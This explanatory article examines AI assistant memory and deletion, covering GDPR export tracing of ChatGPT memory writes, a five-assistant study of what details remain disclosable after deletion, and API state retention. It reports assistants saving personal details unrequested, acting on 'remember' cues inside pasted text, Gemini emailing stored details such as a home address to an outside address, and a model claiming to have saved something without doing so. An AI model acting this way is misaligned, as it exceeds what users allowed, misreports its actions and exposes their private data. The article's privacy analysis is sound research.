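Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people the right to ask a company whether it processes personal data about them and to receive a copy. The company normally has a month to respond and can leave some things out, for instance to protect other people's rights. The right also covers personal data that the company's download tool doesn't include, so a user who finds something missing from an export can ask for it separately.

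Researchers have no such right to other people's data, so they ask users to request their own files and donate them. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a website that explained this process and its risks to ChatGPT users. Participants had to donate their conversations but could withhold most other files, and the researchers did not collect the file with names, email addresses and phone numbers.

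Conversations can still identify people, and a donor may not be able to have them deleted. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), another study of donated ChatGPT histories, the consent form warned that the researchers could not delete a history on request because they kept no link between the person and the file.

### Tracing a memory to the message that triggered it

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) is the earlier study behind the 96% figure that Jarin and colleagues cite. It analysed part of the collection described in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, using files from 80 people recruited through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. About a third lived in the United States, where the GDPR generally gives residents no right of access, but OpenAI's export tool isn't limited to Europeans.

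When ChatGPT saved a memory, the model sent the new entry to the `bio` tool, which replied "model set context updated". In addition to the transcript, the exported conversation file kept both messages, each with a "parent" field pointing to the message before it. Dash and colleagues searched for the tool's reply, followed its parent field to the message containing the new entry, and then went back to the user's message before that.

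Suppose our user in Leeds had typed "I'm vegetarian, what can I cook with lentils?" The file might contain her question, a message to `bio` reading "User is vegetarian", the tool's reply and a recipe. On screen, she would see the question, the recipe and perhaps a "memory updated" notice. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found in their own tests that this notice did not appear every time ChatGPT saved something.

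The search found 2,050 entries in 1,058 conversations, from 65 of the 80 participants. Those conversations contained 22,971 turns, each consisting of one user message and the reply, so about 9% of turns triggered an entry. The rate across all the participants' conversations would be lower, because this count leaves out those with no memory updates.

These entries record past writes, so they may differ from the list on the memory page. If our user removed the vegetarian note from that page, the write would still appear in the exported chat. If she deleted the chat but kept the note, the researchers would miss the note. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* says that an export cannot restore deleted chats.

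The method also misses everything ChatGPT's background process extracted from chat history. According to OpenAI, only saved memories were written during the conversation, so the background process would leave no `bio` message to trace.

### Did users ask for these entries?

To check whether users had asked ChatGPT to save these memories, Dash and colleagues searched the triggering messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that", "store", "save" and "forget". Only 84 of the 2,050 messages, or 4%, contained one. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT had created the memories from the other 96% unilaterally.

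The 96% figure means only that the search found no such phrase in the message immediately before the save. The search could miss a clear request such as "From now on, never suggest meat", and it would miss a request made three messages earlier. The search phrases are all in English, while 30 of the 65 participants with memories mainly used other languages. The search can also match messages that aren't requests, such as "which store sells tofu?", which contains "store".

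Zaman and Hoque partly addressed the language problem. They searched a different set of donated exports for triggers in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and allowed for misspellings. They still found requests for only 4.64% of 7,051 memory records. Even if Dash and colleagues had missed four requests for every one they found, about 80% of their entries would remain unrequested. Most entries were therefore probably unrequested, though the exact share is less certain.

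OpenAI's documentation said that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, so an unrequested entry doesn't by itself contradict the documentation. But it also said that ChatGPT was trained not to proactively remember sensitive information. To test that claim, the researchers had to classify the entries by content.

### What the entries contained

Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label the entries using the GDPR's definitions. It labelled 28% as containing personal data and 7% as containing special-category data, such as health or religion. To check the labels, two of the researchers labelled 100 English entries by hand. They agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with the model only 74% on average across the two categories.

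That makes 28% a rough estimate. Suppose the 74% agreement applied to the personal-data label alone and the human labels were correct. The true share would be 2% if every disagreement were a false alarm by the model, and 54% if every disagreement were a miss. The errors probably cancel to some extent.

The GDPR defines personal data more broadly than the 28% figure suggests, as any information relating to an identifiable person. This arguably includes "User is vegetarian" when the note is stored in an account with the user's email address. The 28% is better read as the share of entries that GPT-4o classified as revealing by themselves.

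GPT-4o also labeled 52% of entries as containing psychological information. Its labels matched the human labels 93% of the time, but the category is very broad. Nearly three-quarters of these entries recorded "desires", which include ordinary preferences and goals. Examples of psychological information include a user not having known what a Gantt chart was and a user feeling lonely despite having friends and family.

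The last main finding, that 84% of memories were directly grounded in what the user had said, is based on word overlap. The researchers measured the share of an entry's words that also appeared in the user's context. The average was 47% for the triggering message alone, 63% with the user's earlier messages in the conversation added, and 70% with earlier memories from that conversation added. It reached 84% only when they also included memories from past conversations, so a later copy of an invented memory could look well grounded because it matched the earlier one. Word overlap can also miss a reversal of meaning, because "I'm not vegetarian" contains the important word in "User is vegetarian".

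In a second check that addressed meaning more directly, GPT-4o judged 77% of entries to be stated in or paraphrased from the user's context, 14% to be logical inferences, and 9% to be weakly supported or unsupported. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. Some apparently unsupported entries probably came from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not see, so anyone checking an export for invented memories also needs those files.

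Dash and colleagues also used the traced pairs of messages and entries to train or prompt open models to predict what ChatGPT would save from a given message. When the researchers compared the predictions with the real entries, they rated most as close. They then used the models to suggest less personal wording for messages. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" became a request for strategies for quitting. GPT-4o judged at least 94% of the rewrites more private, but the test used only about 36 queries. Imitating the entries also doesn't show how ChatGPT's own system chooses them.

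The participants were also unusual. All had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use, nearly three-quarters were men, and all agreed to donate their chat histories. People with especially sensitive histories may have declined. The percentages therefore describe this group better than they describe ChatGPT users in general.

### A larger collection, with fewer checks

In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Kiran Garimella examined 12,112 unique memories from 766 of about 1,200 people who had donated exports. He found that about 65% contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user worked. Names appeared in 14.6% of the memories, compared with between 11% and 12% of all entries in Dash and colleagues' data (41% of the entries with personal data). The similarity is encouraging because Garimella's donors included people in India, Brazil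 and Pakistan.

His labels came from GPT-5, and he reports spot checks but no agreement rate with human annotators. The analysis took a few hours and cost less than $10 in API fees. He calls it a first pass and says the results may not be fully correct.

Classification errors matter most for the rare categories. GPT-5 flagged 84 memories, or 0.7%, as highly sensitive. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless memories, those errors alone would produce about 120 flags, more than the actual total. The individual cases he read are stronger evidence. One memory contained a student's MySQL username and password, and another contained a token that would give access to a Mixpanel account. These two verified examples show that ChatGPT sometimes saved credentials, but not how often.

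Garimella reports that only 0.6% of memories showed signs of an explicit request, far below the 4% in Dash and colleagues' study. He doesn't say whether GPT-5, which classified the memories, was given the user's message or only the stored memory. A classifier given only the memory would miss most requests, because "User is vegetarian" reads the same whether or not the user asked ChatGPT to save it.

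He also combined each person's memories to estimate how easily someone could identify that person. Of the 577 people with at least three memories, he put 83% at medium risk and 2.3% at high risk. But he extracted the memories from the exported histories, so some may no longer have been in the store. A combined profile could therefore overstate what ChatGPT had available at any one time, for example by including an old address with a new employer.

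Zaman and Hoque probably used the same donated data as the other analysis, since both found 766 users with memories and refer to the same data collection. The two analyses should therefore not count as independent confirmations. Their totals may differ because Zaman and Hoque grouped entries by conversation.

Their health figures also need caution. Their model classed 2,899 of the 7,051 records (41%) as health disclosures, but it gave 5,760 records the lowest risk score, meaning they contained no personal health data or were entirely general. At least 1,608 records must have received both labels.

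### What a logged write proves

The tool's reply in an export is good evidence that the service saved an entry. It is better evidence than "I've saved that" in the visible answer, because a model can write that sentence without calling the tool. The export also preserves the entry's wording and the conversation in which ChatGPT created it. If our user disputes how the assistant learned that she is vegetarian, these records may resolve the dispute.

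The logged write doesn't show that the service later retrieved the note or that the note influenced an answer. Dash and colleagues suggest that earlier memories may influence later ones, because the word overlap rises from 70% to 84% when memories from past conversations are included. This rise is at most indirect evidence of retrieval. Someone who discusses the same novel every week will produce similar notes even if ChatGPT never looks at the old ones, and adding more text to the comparison makes matching words more likely.

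### What current exports contain

ChatGPT's export is a ZIP file with conversations in JSON (a structured text format) and a viewer that opens in a browser. OpenAI says it also includes "other relevant account data", but the help page doesn't mention a memory file. Zaman and Hoque report that, to the best of their knowledge, exports no longer contained memory entries as of September 2026, so the tracing method may work only on older exports.

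A user can check this with her own export. She tells ChatGPT the name of her quiz team, Walnut Ferry, confirms that it appears on the memory page, and deletes the chat. After checking that no other chat contains the name, she requests an export and searches every file for it. If she finds the name, the file that contains it may show where else the service keeps it. If she doesn't, but the memory page still shows the name, the export has left out something the service stores.

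Anthropic's *Export your Claude data* mentions only conversation and user data, but people who opened their exports also found stored memories. Portable AI Memory's *Anthropic / Claude* lists a file called `memories.json` in a February 2026 export, containing a summary drawn from conversations and separate memories for projects. In The Local Stack's *I Asked an AI Chatbot for My Data*, a user quotes from his own 24 KB copy, which described his job, emotional state and travel plans. He wrote the post with an AI's help, so the post's interpretations deserve less weight than the file itself.

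Zaman and Hoque, by contrast, found no memory field for Claude. The account they exported may have had no memories, and one failure to find the file is weak evidence against two descriptions of its contents. MemoryPlugin, a company that sells memory software, says in *See everything Claude remembers about you* that newer exports contain a separate file for each topic, with the time of its last update.

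Claude users can compare the exported `memories.json` with two other sources. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* says that the settings page shows memory exactly as Claude sees it, and suggests asking Claude to write out its memories verbatim. A line that appears only in Claude's reply may be invented, while a line that appears only in the file would cast doubt on the claim about the settings page, unless the memory changed after the export.

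Gemini users download their chats through Google Takeout, Google's general export service. The University of Michigan's *Google: Export Gemini Chat History* describes the export as an HTML file of chat threads, and Zaman and Hoque found no specific memory field in the export. Yet Google's privacy notice for Gemini lists chat summaries, "personalised insights" and the model's thinking steps among the information Google collects. The export may therefore omit the derived material most useful to a tester.

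An export can also show things the user never saw. Google's *Export Gemini data* says that its Data Export tool for organizations includes all three draft responses Gemini generated for each prompt, although the user normally sees only one.

| Export | Conversations | Stored memory | Main gaps or uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | JSON files | `bio` entries in older exports; none found in September 2026 by Zaman and Hoque | The current memory summary and the profile behind it |
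| Claude | JSON file | `memories.json`, according to Portable AI Memory | Anthropic's export page doesn't mention this file |
| Gemini, through Takeout | HTML file of chat threads | No specific field found by Zaman and Hoque | Chat summaries, personalized insights and thinking steps |

None of these descriptions mentions a record of which memories the service put into the context for each reply. A shared ChatGPT conversation doesn't provide one, because OpenAI leaves the memory sources out of shared links. Older ChatGPT exports included messages to and from `bio`, so a conversation file can preserve some tool calls, but OpenAI doesn't promise on its export page to include every search or code run.

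A user in the EU can ask for the missing material by name. For Gemini, she could request the chat summaries and personalized insights listed in the privacy notice. For ChatGPT, she could ask for the current memory summary, the information behind it and any record of when the service used it. If the company replies that it keeps no such record, she can't verify that from the export, but a regulator or court may be able to demand more.

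## Is more remembered than the memory page shows, and does deletion remove it?

A data export can show that a service once saved a note, but not whether the assistant can produce details missing from the memory page, or whether it still can after the user has deleted everything she can find. Someone has to question the live product to learn that.

In *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, Joshi (2025) describes asking ChatGPT what it knew about the writer's personal life and getting an answer that didn't fully match the list of saved memories. Joshi suspected that ChatGPT had searched old conversations, while the list held a smaller selection for long-term use. Jarin and colleagues set out to measure this mismatch across several products, and then to check what remained after deletion.

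### Two invented people and 83 details

The researchers invented two people and gave each one values for 83 attributes, including blood type, credit score, a job promotion, a favourite food and a history of self-harm. They tested free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot made by Luka. They collected about 3,800 sessions over June and July 2026.

For the ordinary conversations, they had a language model write about 13 chats per person, in which the person revealed the details while getting help with something else, such as an email or a budget. The person never asked the assistant to remember anything. For the pasted-text version, the person pasted in a document or email containing cues such as "remember", then asked for help with it in the next message.

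The researchers then questioned the assistants in three conditions: with all memory available, with the chats deleted but saved memories kept, and with both deleted. They asked about each detail directly, with questions such as "Do you remember my blood type? If yes, tell me exactly." They also asked indirectly, using a task that needed the detail, an urgent half-finished sentence for the assistant to complete, and a scenario that combined trust with time pressure. Finally, they asked "What do you remember about me?" and copied the memory page. They ran everything three times, which gives 498 direct questions (83 details, two people, three runs) for each assistant in each condition.

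The study reports both the percentage of details stored and the disclosure rate. A detail counts as stored if it appears at least once on the memory page or in a reply to the general question or a direct one. The disclosure rate is the percentage of replies that contain the right answer. After ordinary conversations, ChatGPT gave 71% of the details at least once when asked directly, but only 35.0% of its replies to those direct questions contained the right answer.

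### What the memory page left out

The storage figures come from the setting where only the chats were deleted. The table shows the results after ordinary conversations as numbers of details out of 83, converted from the published percentages. Replika's total was calculated from the average for the five products.

| Assistant | On the memory page | From direct questions | Gap in percentage points | Found by any method | Found, but not on the page |
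|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 59 | 31.3 | 67 | 34 |
| Gemini | 0 | 25 | 30.1 | 28 | 28 |
| Copilot | 0 | 29 | 34.9 | 33 | 33 |
| Claude | 21 | 21 | 0.0 | 26 | 5 |
| Replika | 32 | 40 | 9.6 | 49 | 17 |

Claude's gap is zero because its memory page and the direct questions each produced 21 details. Across all methods, the researchers found 26, so Claude disclosed five details that its page did not show. The last column is therefore the better measure.

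Jarin and colleagues put the average gap at around 20%, or 20 percentage points of everything they planted. This makes the gap sound smaller than it is, because across the five products the memory pages showed 86 of the 203 details that the researchers found, or 42%.

How much a gap matters depends on what the provider promises. The 34 details missing from ChatGPT's summary don't contradict OpenAI, which says the summary leaves things out. Anthropic says Claude's page is complete, so even five missing details would be a problem if they were in memory. But lucky guesses could explain as few as five. Guessing can add to what the assistant appears to remember, but not to what the page shows. An assistant that guesses a detail correctly 10% of the time has a 27% chance of getting at least one right in three tries and a 47% chance in six.

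The missing details may also have come from somewhere other than saved memories. Deleting the chats reduced correct replies to direct questions only from 27.5% to 23.8% on average. Saved memories may already have been supplying most of the answers. Or the service may still have been using information from the deleted chats, in which case a memory page could list every saved memory and still omit much of what the assistant disclosed.

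Copilot's memory page was empty after the ordinary conversation but listed 33 details after the pasted-text version, so the page itself worked. Copilot seems to have put details on the page when the text contained a cue such as "remember", and kept details from ordinary conversation elsewhere. Gemini's page stayed empty in both versions.

The general question was a poor substitute for the page. Claude gave only 5 details in reply, although its page listed 21. Copilot gave 15, fewer than half of the 33 that the researchers found by all methods. Microsoft recommends asking Copilot the general question as a check for users of personal accounts.

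Even a direct question can fail to reveal what an assistant remembers. With all memory available, Replika never gave the person's legal name when asked directly, but gave it in 75% of replies to the urgent half-finished sentence. It disclosed certain health details only when a task called for them. So our user in Leeds could ask "Do you remember my diet?", be told "no", and still receive a list of vegetarian restaurants an hour later.

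### Pasted text and outgoing email

Pasted text with memory cues increased storage in four of the five assistants. Copilot's total rose most, from 39.8% of the details to 65.1%, and Claude's rose from 31.3% to 47.0%. Claude stored no identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, after ordinary conversations, but stored half of them after pasted text. In a smaller trial with 12 details, most assistants stored more with pasted cues than when the user explicitly asked them to remember.

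If a user pastes in a colleague's email for a summary and the email contains "remember that I've moved", the assistant may save a memory the user didn't want. It has to distinguish whether "remember" is an instruction from the user or part of the pasted text.

Judging by the averages, Replika's total instead fell from 49 details to 39. Pasted text may suit Replika less well, but a drop of ten details also suggests how much results can vary in a study with two invented people. ChatGPT's increase, from 67 details to 70, is too small to mean much.

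An assistant can also send stored details to outsiders. In the email experiment, which used pasted text and left all memory available, Gemini sent 59 of the 83 details to an outside address at least once, including a home address and a mother's maiden name. The researchers tested only Gemini because the other assistants would not complete such tasks by themselves. The 59 details are not comparable with the 37 that the researchers counted as stored by Gemini after pasted text, because Gemini could also draw on the old chats in the email test.

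### What came back after deletion

For the last setting, the researchers deleted the chats, then the saved memories, and waited 48 hours before asking again. The table shows how often the assistants answered direct questions correctly. The chats were already gone in the "before" columns, so the difference should come from deleting the saved memories.

| Assistant | Ordinary chats, before | Ordinary chats, after | Pasted text, before | Pasted text, after |
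|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | about 21% | 17.8% |

Jarin and colleagues conclude that deletion controls are unreliable, since all five assistants still disclosed something. That conclusion is too strong for Claude after ordinary conversations. Its 0.6% disclosure rate represents three replies out of 498, and a grading model that errs on 1% of replies could produce about five false hits. Claude's 5.0% rate after pasted text is harder to attribute to grading errors. Replika's results are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't describe how the researchers deleted its memories.

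Following ordinary conversations, Copilot answered almost as well after deletion as before, with a difference of one percentage point, or about five replies. ChatGPT still disclosed ulcerative colitis, an H-1B visa approval, drug use and estrangement from parents after deletion.

The paper's discussion also gives a figure of 14.5% for ChatGPT after pasted text. This figure averages the direct and indirect questions, so it can't be compared with the 26.7% for direct questions alone. In a like-for-like comparison, ChatGPT did slightly worse after pasted text.

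### Could the assistants have been guessing?

Because the researchers describe no never-told control, nobody knows how often the assistants would have guessed correctly. The published results allow a partial answer.

The Copilot results include something close to an accidental control. The researchers asked Copilot about the same invented people in both versions of the test. If it could guess 23.8% of the answers without any memory, it should have done about as well after the pasted-text version, but it scored only 1.9%. The 23.8% must therefore come mostly from retained information, unless Microsoft changed Copilot between the two runs in a way that made it much less likely to guess.

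The same comparison is less reassuring for ChatGPT. Its two rates were more than ten points apart before deletion, but afterwards they were 26.7% and 28.3%. Guessing at a constant rate would produce roughly equal rates like these, but so would a hidden profile containing the same facts in both versions.

Some of the answers are very hard to guess, because ulcerative colitis is uncommon and few people have an H-1B visa. But for pasted text, the researchers mainly list sexual orientation, relationship status, alcohol use and household information, all of which have a few common answers. The assistant could well guess some of these correctly on an account where the user had never shared them.

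The questions themselves may also have given away some answers. Several attributes are named after the event itself, such as a job promotion, a relocation or a divorce, so asking "Do you remember my job promotion?" reveals part of the answer. With ordinary conversations, disclosure after deletion was highest for life events, at 20.0%, and much lower for identifiers. The researchers also asked an average of about 20 questions per chat, so one question or reply could supply clues for the next. But Gemini and Claude answered almost none of the same questions correctly after ordinary conversations, so the wording can't have given much away to those two.

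Counting wrong answers would help settle this, because an assistant that chooses at random between single, married, divorced and widowed gives about three wrong answers for every right one. Jarin and colleagues had a label for wrong values but don't report how often they used it.

### Slow deletion and leftover summaries

Two days may have been too short a wait. OpenAI warns that deletions and memory updates can take time to propagate, but doesn't say how long. A slow deletion would still matter to our user, who expects a deleted note to stop affecting her chats. But finding that ChatGPT used deleted information for at least two days supports a much weaker claim than that ChatGPT kept it.

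Gemini's results suggest that deletion can take time to work. Google's documentation described an option to delete all memories, but the researchers couldn't find it in the product, so they repeated the steps for deleting chats. Correct replies after ordinary conversations then fell from 10.3% to zero. Because both deletions used the same method, the first may have needed longer to take effect. The second may also have removed test chats in which Gemini had repeated the details.

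The researchers may also have missed a copy when deleting. OpenAI tells users who want to remove something from ChatGPT's memory to clear it from saved memories, the memory summary, regular and archived chats, Library files and connected apps. The paper describes deleting all chats and all saved memories, but not clearing a memory summary or the Library. Some of the planted conversations asked for help producing documents, and according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a file saved separately from a chat remains after the user deletes the chat.

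A surviving summary would explain why ChatGPT could produce so many details after the researchers had used both delete buttons. It would also mean that the buttons worked as labeled and that the paper's term "complete memory deletion" is an overstatement. Most users would probably also assume that the two buttons delete everything.

In *CRITICAL PRIVACY BUG*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that details from a personal dossier returned in every new chat, even after they deleted the dossier from the settings and told ChatGPT to erase everything. If the user had kept the original chats, ChatGPT could have rebuilt the dossier from them. The post is one unverified report, but it shows that a better test would need to distinguish a failed deletion from a dossier rebuilt from old chats.

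Our user could run such a test with random markers. She plants several in one ChatGPT account, deletes them from every place on OpenAI's list, and asks about a different one on each test date. She also runs a control that was never told the markers. Day 40 is a sensible final test date because it falls after OpenAI's 30-day limit for scheduled deletion.

| Explanation | Never-told account | Test account after 2 days | Test account after 40 days |
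|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Some correct answers | About the same | About the same |
| Slow deletion | None | Some correct answers | None |
| A surviving copy | None | Some correct answers | Some correct answers |

With random markers, the guessing row should stay empty. To test whether guessing explains the published results, she has to use the study's own details, including those that are easy to guess. She could also leave the memory summary in place on a third account. If only that account still produces the markers, the summary is the likely source.

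### Which products do the results describe?

The results apply to free accounts in the summer of 2026. When OpenAI extended chat-history memory to free users in June 2025, it described their version as lightweight, with short-term continuity, while paying users got a longer-term understanding. Paid accounts might therefore hold more information to disclose and delete. Anthropic limits searches of past chats to paid plans, so the study could not test whether Claude's search tool still finds a deleted conversation.

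Some of the products have also changed. Microsoft released an updated Copilot app on 18 August 2026, after the tests. Anthropic has moved users to its newer memory system and let them export their old memories until 9 September. According to mythos.one, a third-party site, deleting a conversation removed it from the older summary but doesn't remove entries from the newer system.

It isn't clear which of the two systems the researchers tested. Claude's page still showed 21 details after they deleted the chats, which fits the newer system but also an older summary that had not yet had its daily update.

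Anyone repeating the study could compare Gemini's answers with the memory summary that Google now offers, instead of with an empty page.

### Four meanings of "deleted"

Suppose our user deletes the note that says she is vegetarian, and it disappears from her memory page. The note is now deleted in the weakest sense, which she can confirm by looking at the page.

She probably also wants the service to stop retrieving it. She can test this by asking about it in new chats, though a negative result wouldn't prove that retrieval has stopped.

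In a stronger sense, deletion means that the company has erased the note from live storage, the systems the running service reads from. No conversation can confirm this, because the company could keep the note but mark it "do not retrieve", and every reply would be the same as if the note no longer existed. Her test can only reveal a failure. If a random marker comes back after she has removed every copy she knows of, the service still has it somewhere.

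The strongest meaning of "deleted" includes removal from backups, the copies a company keeps in case it loses its main data. An assistant doesn't normally read from backups, so its replies can't show whether the data is still there.

For some controls, companies don't promise even the second kind of deletion. OpenAI's "Don't mention this again" option reduces future references to a detail but leaves the original source in place. If our user chooses this option and then asks ChatGPT about her diet, an answer that omits the detail may show only that the setting works. She would learn more by requesting restaurant suggestions many times and comparing them with suggestions from an account that was never told about her diet, because a detail can influence an answer without appearing in it.

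Deletion is hard to define even for someone who can inspect the memory. Ramesh (2026, *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*) modified Gemma 3, an openly available Google model, to record which parts of its stored numerical state came from each exchange. When a user asks to delete an exchange, the modified model stops using the parts that came from it. This model disclosed fewer deleted answers than one that was only told to forget them.

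Ramesh then compared the edited memory with one built by rerunning the conversation without the exchange. An attack could still tell the two apart, probably because the exchange had already influenced later parts of the memory. The test used only eight records, and commercial assistants mostly store notes as text. But text notes can have the same problem. If the assistant used the "vegetarian" note to write a second one saying that our user likes lentil recipes, deleting the first leaves the second in place.

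Ramesh could make this comparison because he could rebuild the memory without the deleted exchange. A ChatGPT user can't do that with her account, so her closest substitute is a control in which the assistant was never told the information.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI and Anthropic both treat removing deleted data from the user's view and erasing it as separate steps. OpenAI removes a deleted chat from the user's account immediately and schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. It makes exceptions for chats it has already de-identified and separated from the account, and for data it must keep for security or legal reasons, which can include a court order. A copy may therefore still exist even though the user can't get the chat back, including through OpenAI's support staff.

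OpenAI states a backup retention period only for Library files, in a passage about Enterprise accounts. An inactive file may remain in backups for up to 30 additional days, or longer if security or legal obligations require it.

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same basic timetable, with more specific exceptions. A deleted chat leaves the user's history immediately and the company's back-end storage within 30 days. However, Anthropic may keep a chat for up to two years if its automated systems flag it as breaking the usage policy, and it keeps data submitted with feedback for five years. If the user has allowed training on her chats, Anthropic may keep de-identified data for up to five years. Deleting a chat prevents its use in future training but doesn't remove it from models already trained.

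These timetables cover chats. For Claude's notes, Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory* quotes Anthropic's promise that a user who resets memory and later turns it back on will "start from scratch". Our user can partly check this by planting a marker, resetting memory and asking for it again, but she can't tell whether Anthropic has erased the old notes or only stopped Claude from using them.

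Google says it first removes deleted Gemini activity from view and then starts deleting it from storage. According to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*, people with work or school accounts can't delete their chats because an administrator controls the activity settings.

Microsoft provides a "Delete all memories" button in the new Copilot app and warns that turning memory off doesn't delete what Copilot has already saved. Its page on these controls gives no deadline for erasure. Users have to delete their chat history separately, through Microsoft's privacy dashboard, so pressing only the memory button leaves one possible source of remembered information in place.

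None of the five companies appears to have replied publicly to the study. Some had commented on memory more generally in an earlier Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times republished as *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing*. Google pointed to a feature that stops chosen information from resurfacing while personalization stays on, and Microsoft said users can delete specific memories or all of them. Anthropic declined to comment. Google's feature, like OpenAI's "Don't mention this again", controls what the assistant brings up, not what the company still holds.

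## What do stateful APIs keep, and what can a developer check?

A developer who uses OpenAI's API can request a stored record by its ID to check whether the server returns it, whereas a ChatGPT user who deletes a chat can only question the assistant about it afterwards. Each API reply also includes a count of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process and providers charge for. But the developer still can't see how the provider assembles the context.

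Suppose she is building a restaurant app that our user in Leeds will use.

### What OpenAI stores

The Responses API is OpenAI's main stateful API, meaning one whose provider keeps earlier turns. OpenAI stores responses for 30 days by default, but developers can turn this off by setting `store` to false. While a response is stored, they can view it in a dashboard or retrieve it by its ID. To continue the conversation, they send the new message with that ID in the `previous_response_id` field, and the server puts the earlier turns back into the context. This makes requests smaller, but OpenAI still bills the earlier tokens as input again.

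The Conversations API keeps a whole conversation under a lasting ID until the developer deletes it. Attaching a response to a conversation removes the 30-day limit on that response's contents. A developer who thinks everything expires after a month could keep a user's messages for years.

Setting `store` to false doesn't stop all storage. OpenAI keeps separate abuse monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default, or longer if it must do so to comply with the law or protect its services. Tools also keep their own state, such as cached web pages and the files in a code container.

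Approved customers can get Zero Data Retention, which keeps their content out of the monitoring logs and makes the API treat `store` as false even if a request sets it to true. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises not to retain these customers' prompts or responses after processing a request. The name is a little too strong, because OpenAI says the setting doesn't cover the Conversations API and that it still keeps images its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material.

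### State the developer holds but can't read

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before answering, and OpenAI shows developers only a summary of them. The API returns the full reasoning as an encrypted item, which the developer stores and sends back but cannot read. According to OpenAI's 2025 guide *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, the company decrypts this item in memory for Zero Data Retention customers, uses it for the next response and then discards it. The only lasting copy is then the encrypted one on the developer's server.

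In June 2026, the examples in OpenAI's *Conversation state* used an extra parameter to request encrypted reasoning. By October, OpenAI was returning it by default. An app that saves complete responses may therefore have started storing encrypted reasoning without any change to its code.

Compaction replaces a long history with a shorter representation so that the conversation can continue. The result is another kind of encrypted item. A developer can request compaction or set a token limit at which the server does it automatically. OpenAI says the item carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" and isn't meant for people to interpret. If `store` is false, OpenAI keeps no data from automatic compaction.

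This makes it harder for the developer to delete information. If our user asks the app to forget her diet, the developer can remove every message that mentions it but can't read an existing compaction item to check whether it contains the word "vegetarian". It would be safer to discard the item and compact the edited history again.

Other providers use similar designs. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's API returns Claude's encrypted reasoning in a field called a signature. According to xAI's *Advanced API Usage*, developers can keep an encrypted compaction item in their own database and send it back unchanged.

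A developer can also keep memories in text files on her own server and have her program add the relevant lines to each request. She can read and correct every line, and she has a record of which ones she sent. The provider receives those lines, so its monitoring logs may still contain them after she deletes the file.

The table shows the main kinds of state, using OpenAI's retention periods as of November 2026.

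| State | Who holds it | Who can read it | How long OpenAI keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored response | OpenAI | OpenAI; the developer, except for the full reasoning | 30 days by default |
| Conversation | OpenAI | OpenAI; the developer, except for the full reasoning | Until the developer deletes it |
| Encrypted item, with `store` set to false | Developer | OpenAI, when the developer sends it back | No stored response, but monitoring logs may hold related content |
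| Abuse monitoring logs | OpenAI | OpenAI | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Memory file on the developer's server | Developer | Developer; OpenAI, for the lines she sends | Monitoring logs may hold those lines |

### Does a reference bring back the same history?

When a developer continues a conversation with `previous_response_id`, she relies on the server to restore the earlier turns and add nothing else. She can test this by storing one opening turn, then continuing it many times by reference and many times by sending all the items herself. If the model receives the same context both ways, the answers should follow the same distribution, even though individual answers vary.

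The two contexts can differ for innocent reasons. According to OpenAI's *Compact conversation*, a reference doesn't carry over the developer's earlier instructions, so she has to send them again. To send the full history, she also needs the reasoning from the opening turn. In *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that the API refused to provide encrypted reasoning for stored responses. If that still happens, the history she sends will lack reasoning that the stored history contains.

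Suppose a developer asks the model which of three restaurants to book, 200 times with the history passed by reference and 200 times with the full history sent. The model picks the restaurants 88, 62 and 50 times by reference, and 91, 58 and 51 times with the full history. A chi-squared test compares these counts with those expected if both methods had the same underlying rates. Chance would then produce a difference at least this large about nine times in ten, so she has no evidence that the histories differ.

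She still can't conclude that they are identical. With 200 runs each way, she has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 14 percentage points in how often the model picks the first restaurant, and would often miss a smaller change. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, which studies how to detect whether a provider has secretly substituted a cheaper model, finds that statistical tests on text outputs need many queries and fail against subtle substitutions. An extra line in the history could be just as hard to detect.

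The developer can also compare the input token counts. If the same conversation comes to 4,310 tokens when she sends it in full and 4,590 when she sends it by reference, the extra 280 tokens need an explanation, even if the answers look the same.

### Removing an encrypted item

A developer can test whether an encrypted item matters by running the same request with and without it. OpenAI reports that keeping reasoning items improved results by about 3% on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, but doesn't give the number of runs. If this means a rise from 60% to 63%, a developer comparing independent runs would need about 4,100 attempts per version for an 80% chance of detecting it. Seeing no change in fifty attempts would be almost no evidence against an effect of that size.

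The developer can get a clearer result by asking the model to choose a random six-digit number in its reasoning and reply only "ready". She then continues from that turn in 40 separate branches, 20 with the encrypted item and 20 without, and asks for the number in each. If 18 of the branches with the item return 481926 and those without it return scattered numbers, the item almost certainly carried the number. She needs the branches without the item because a model may favour certain numbers even when asked for a random one.

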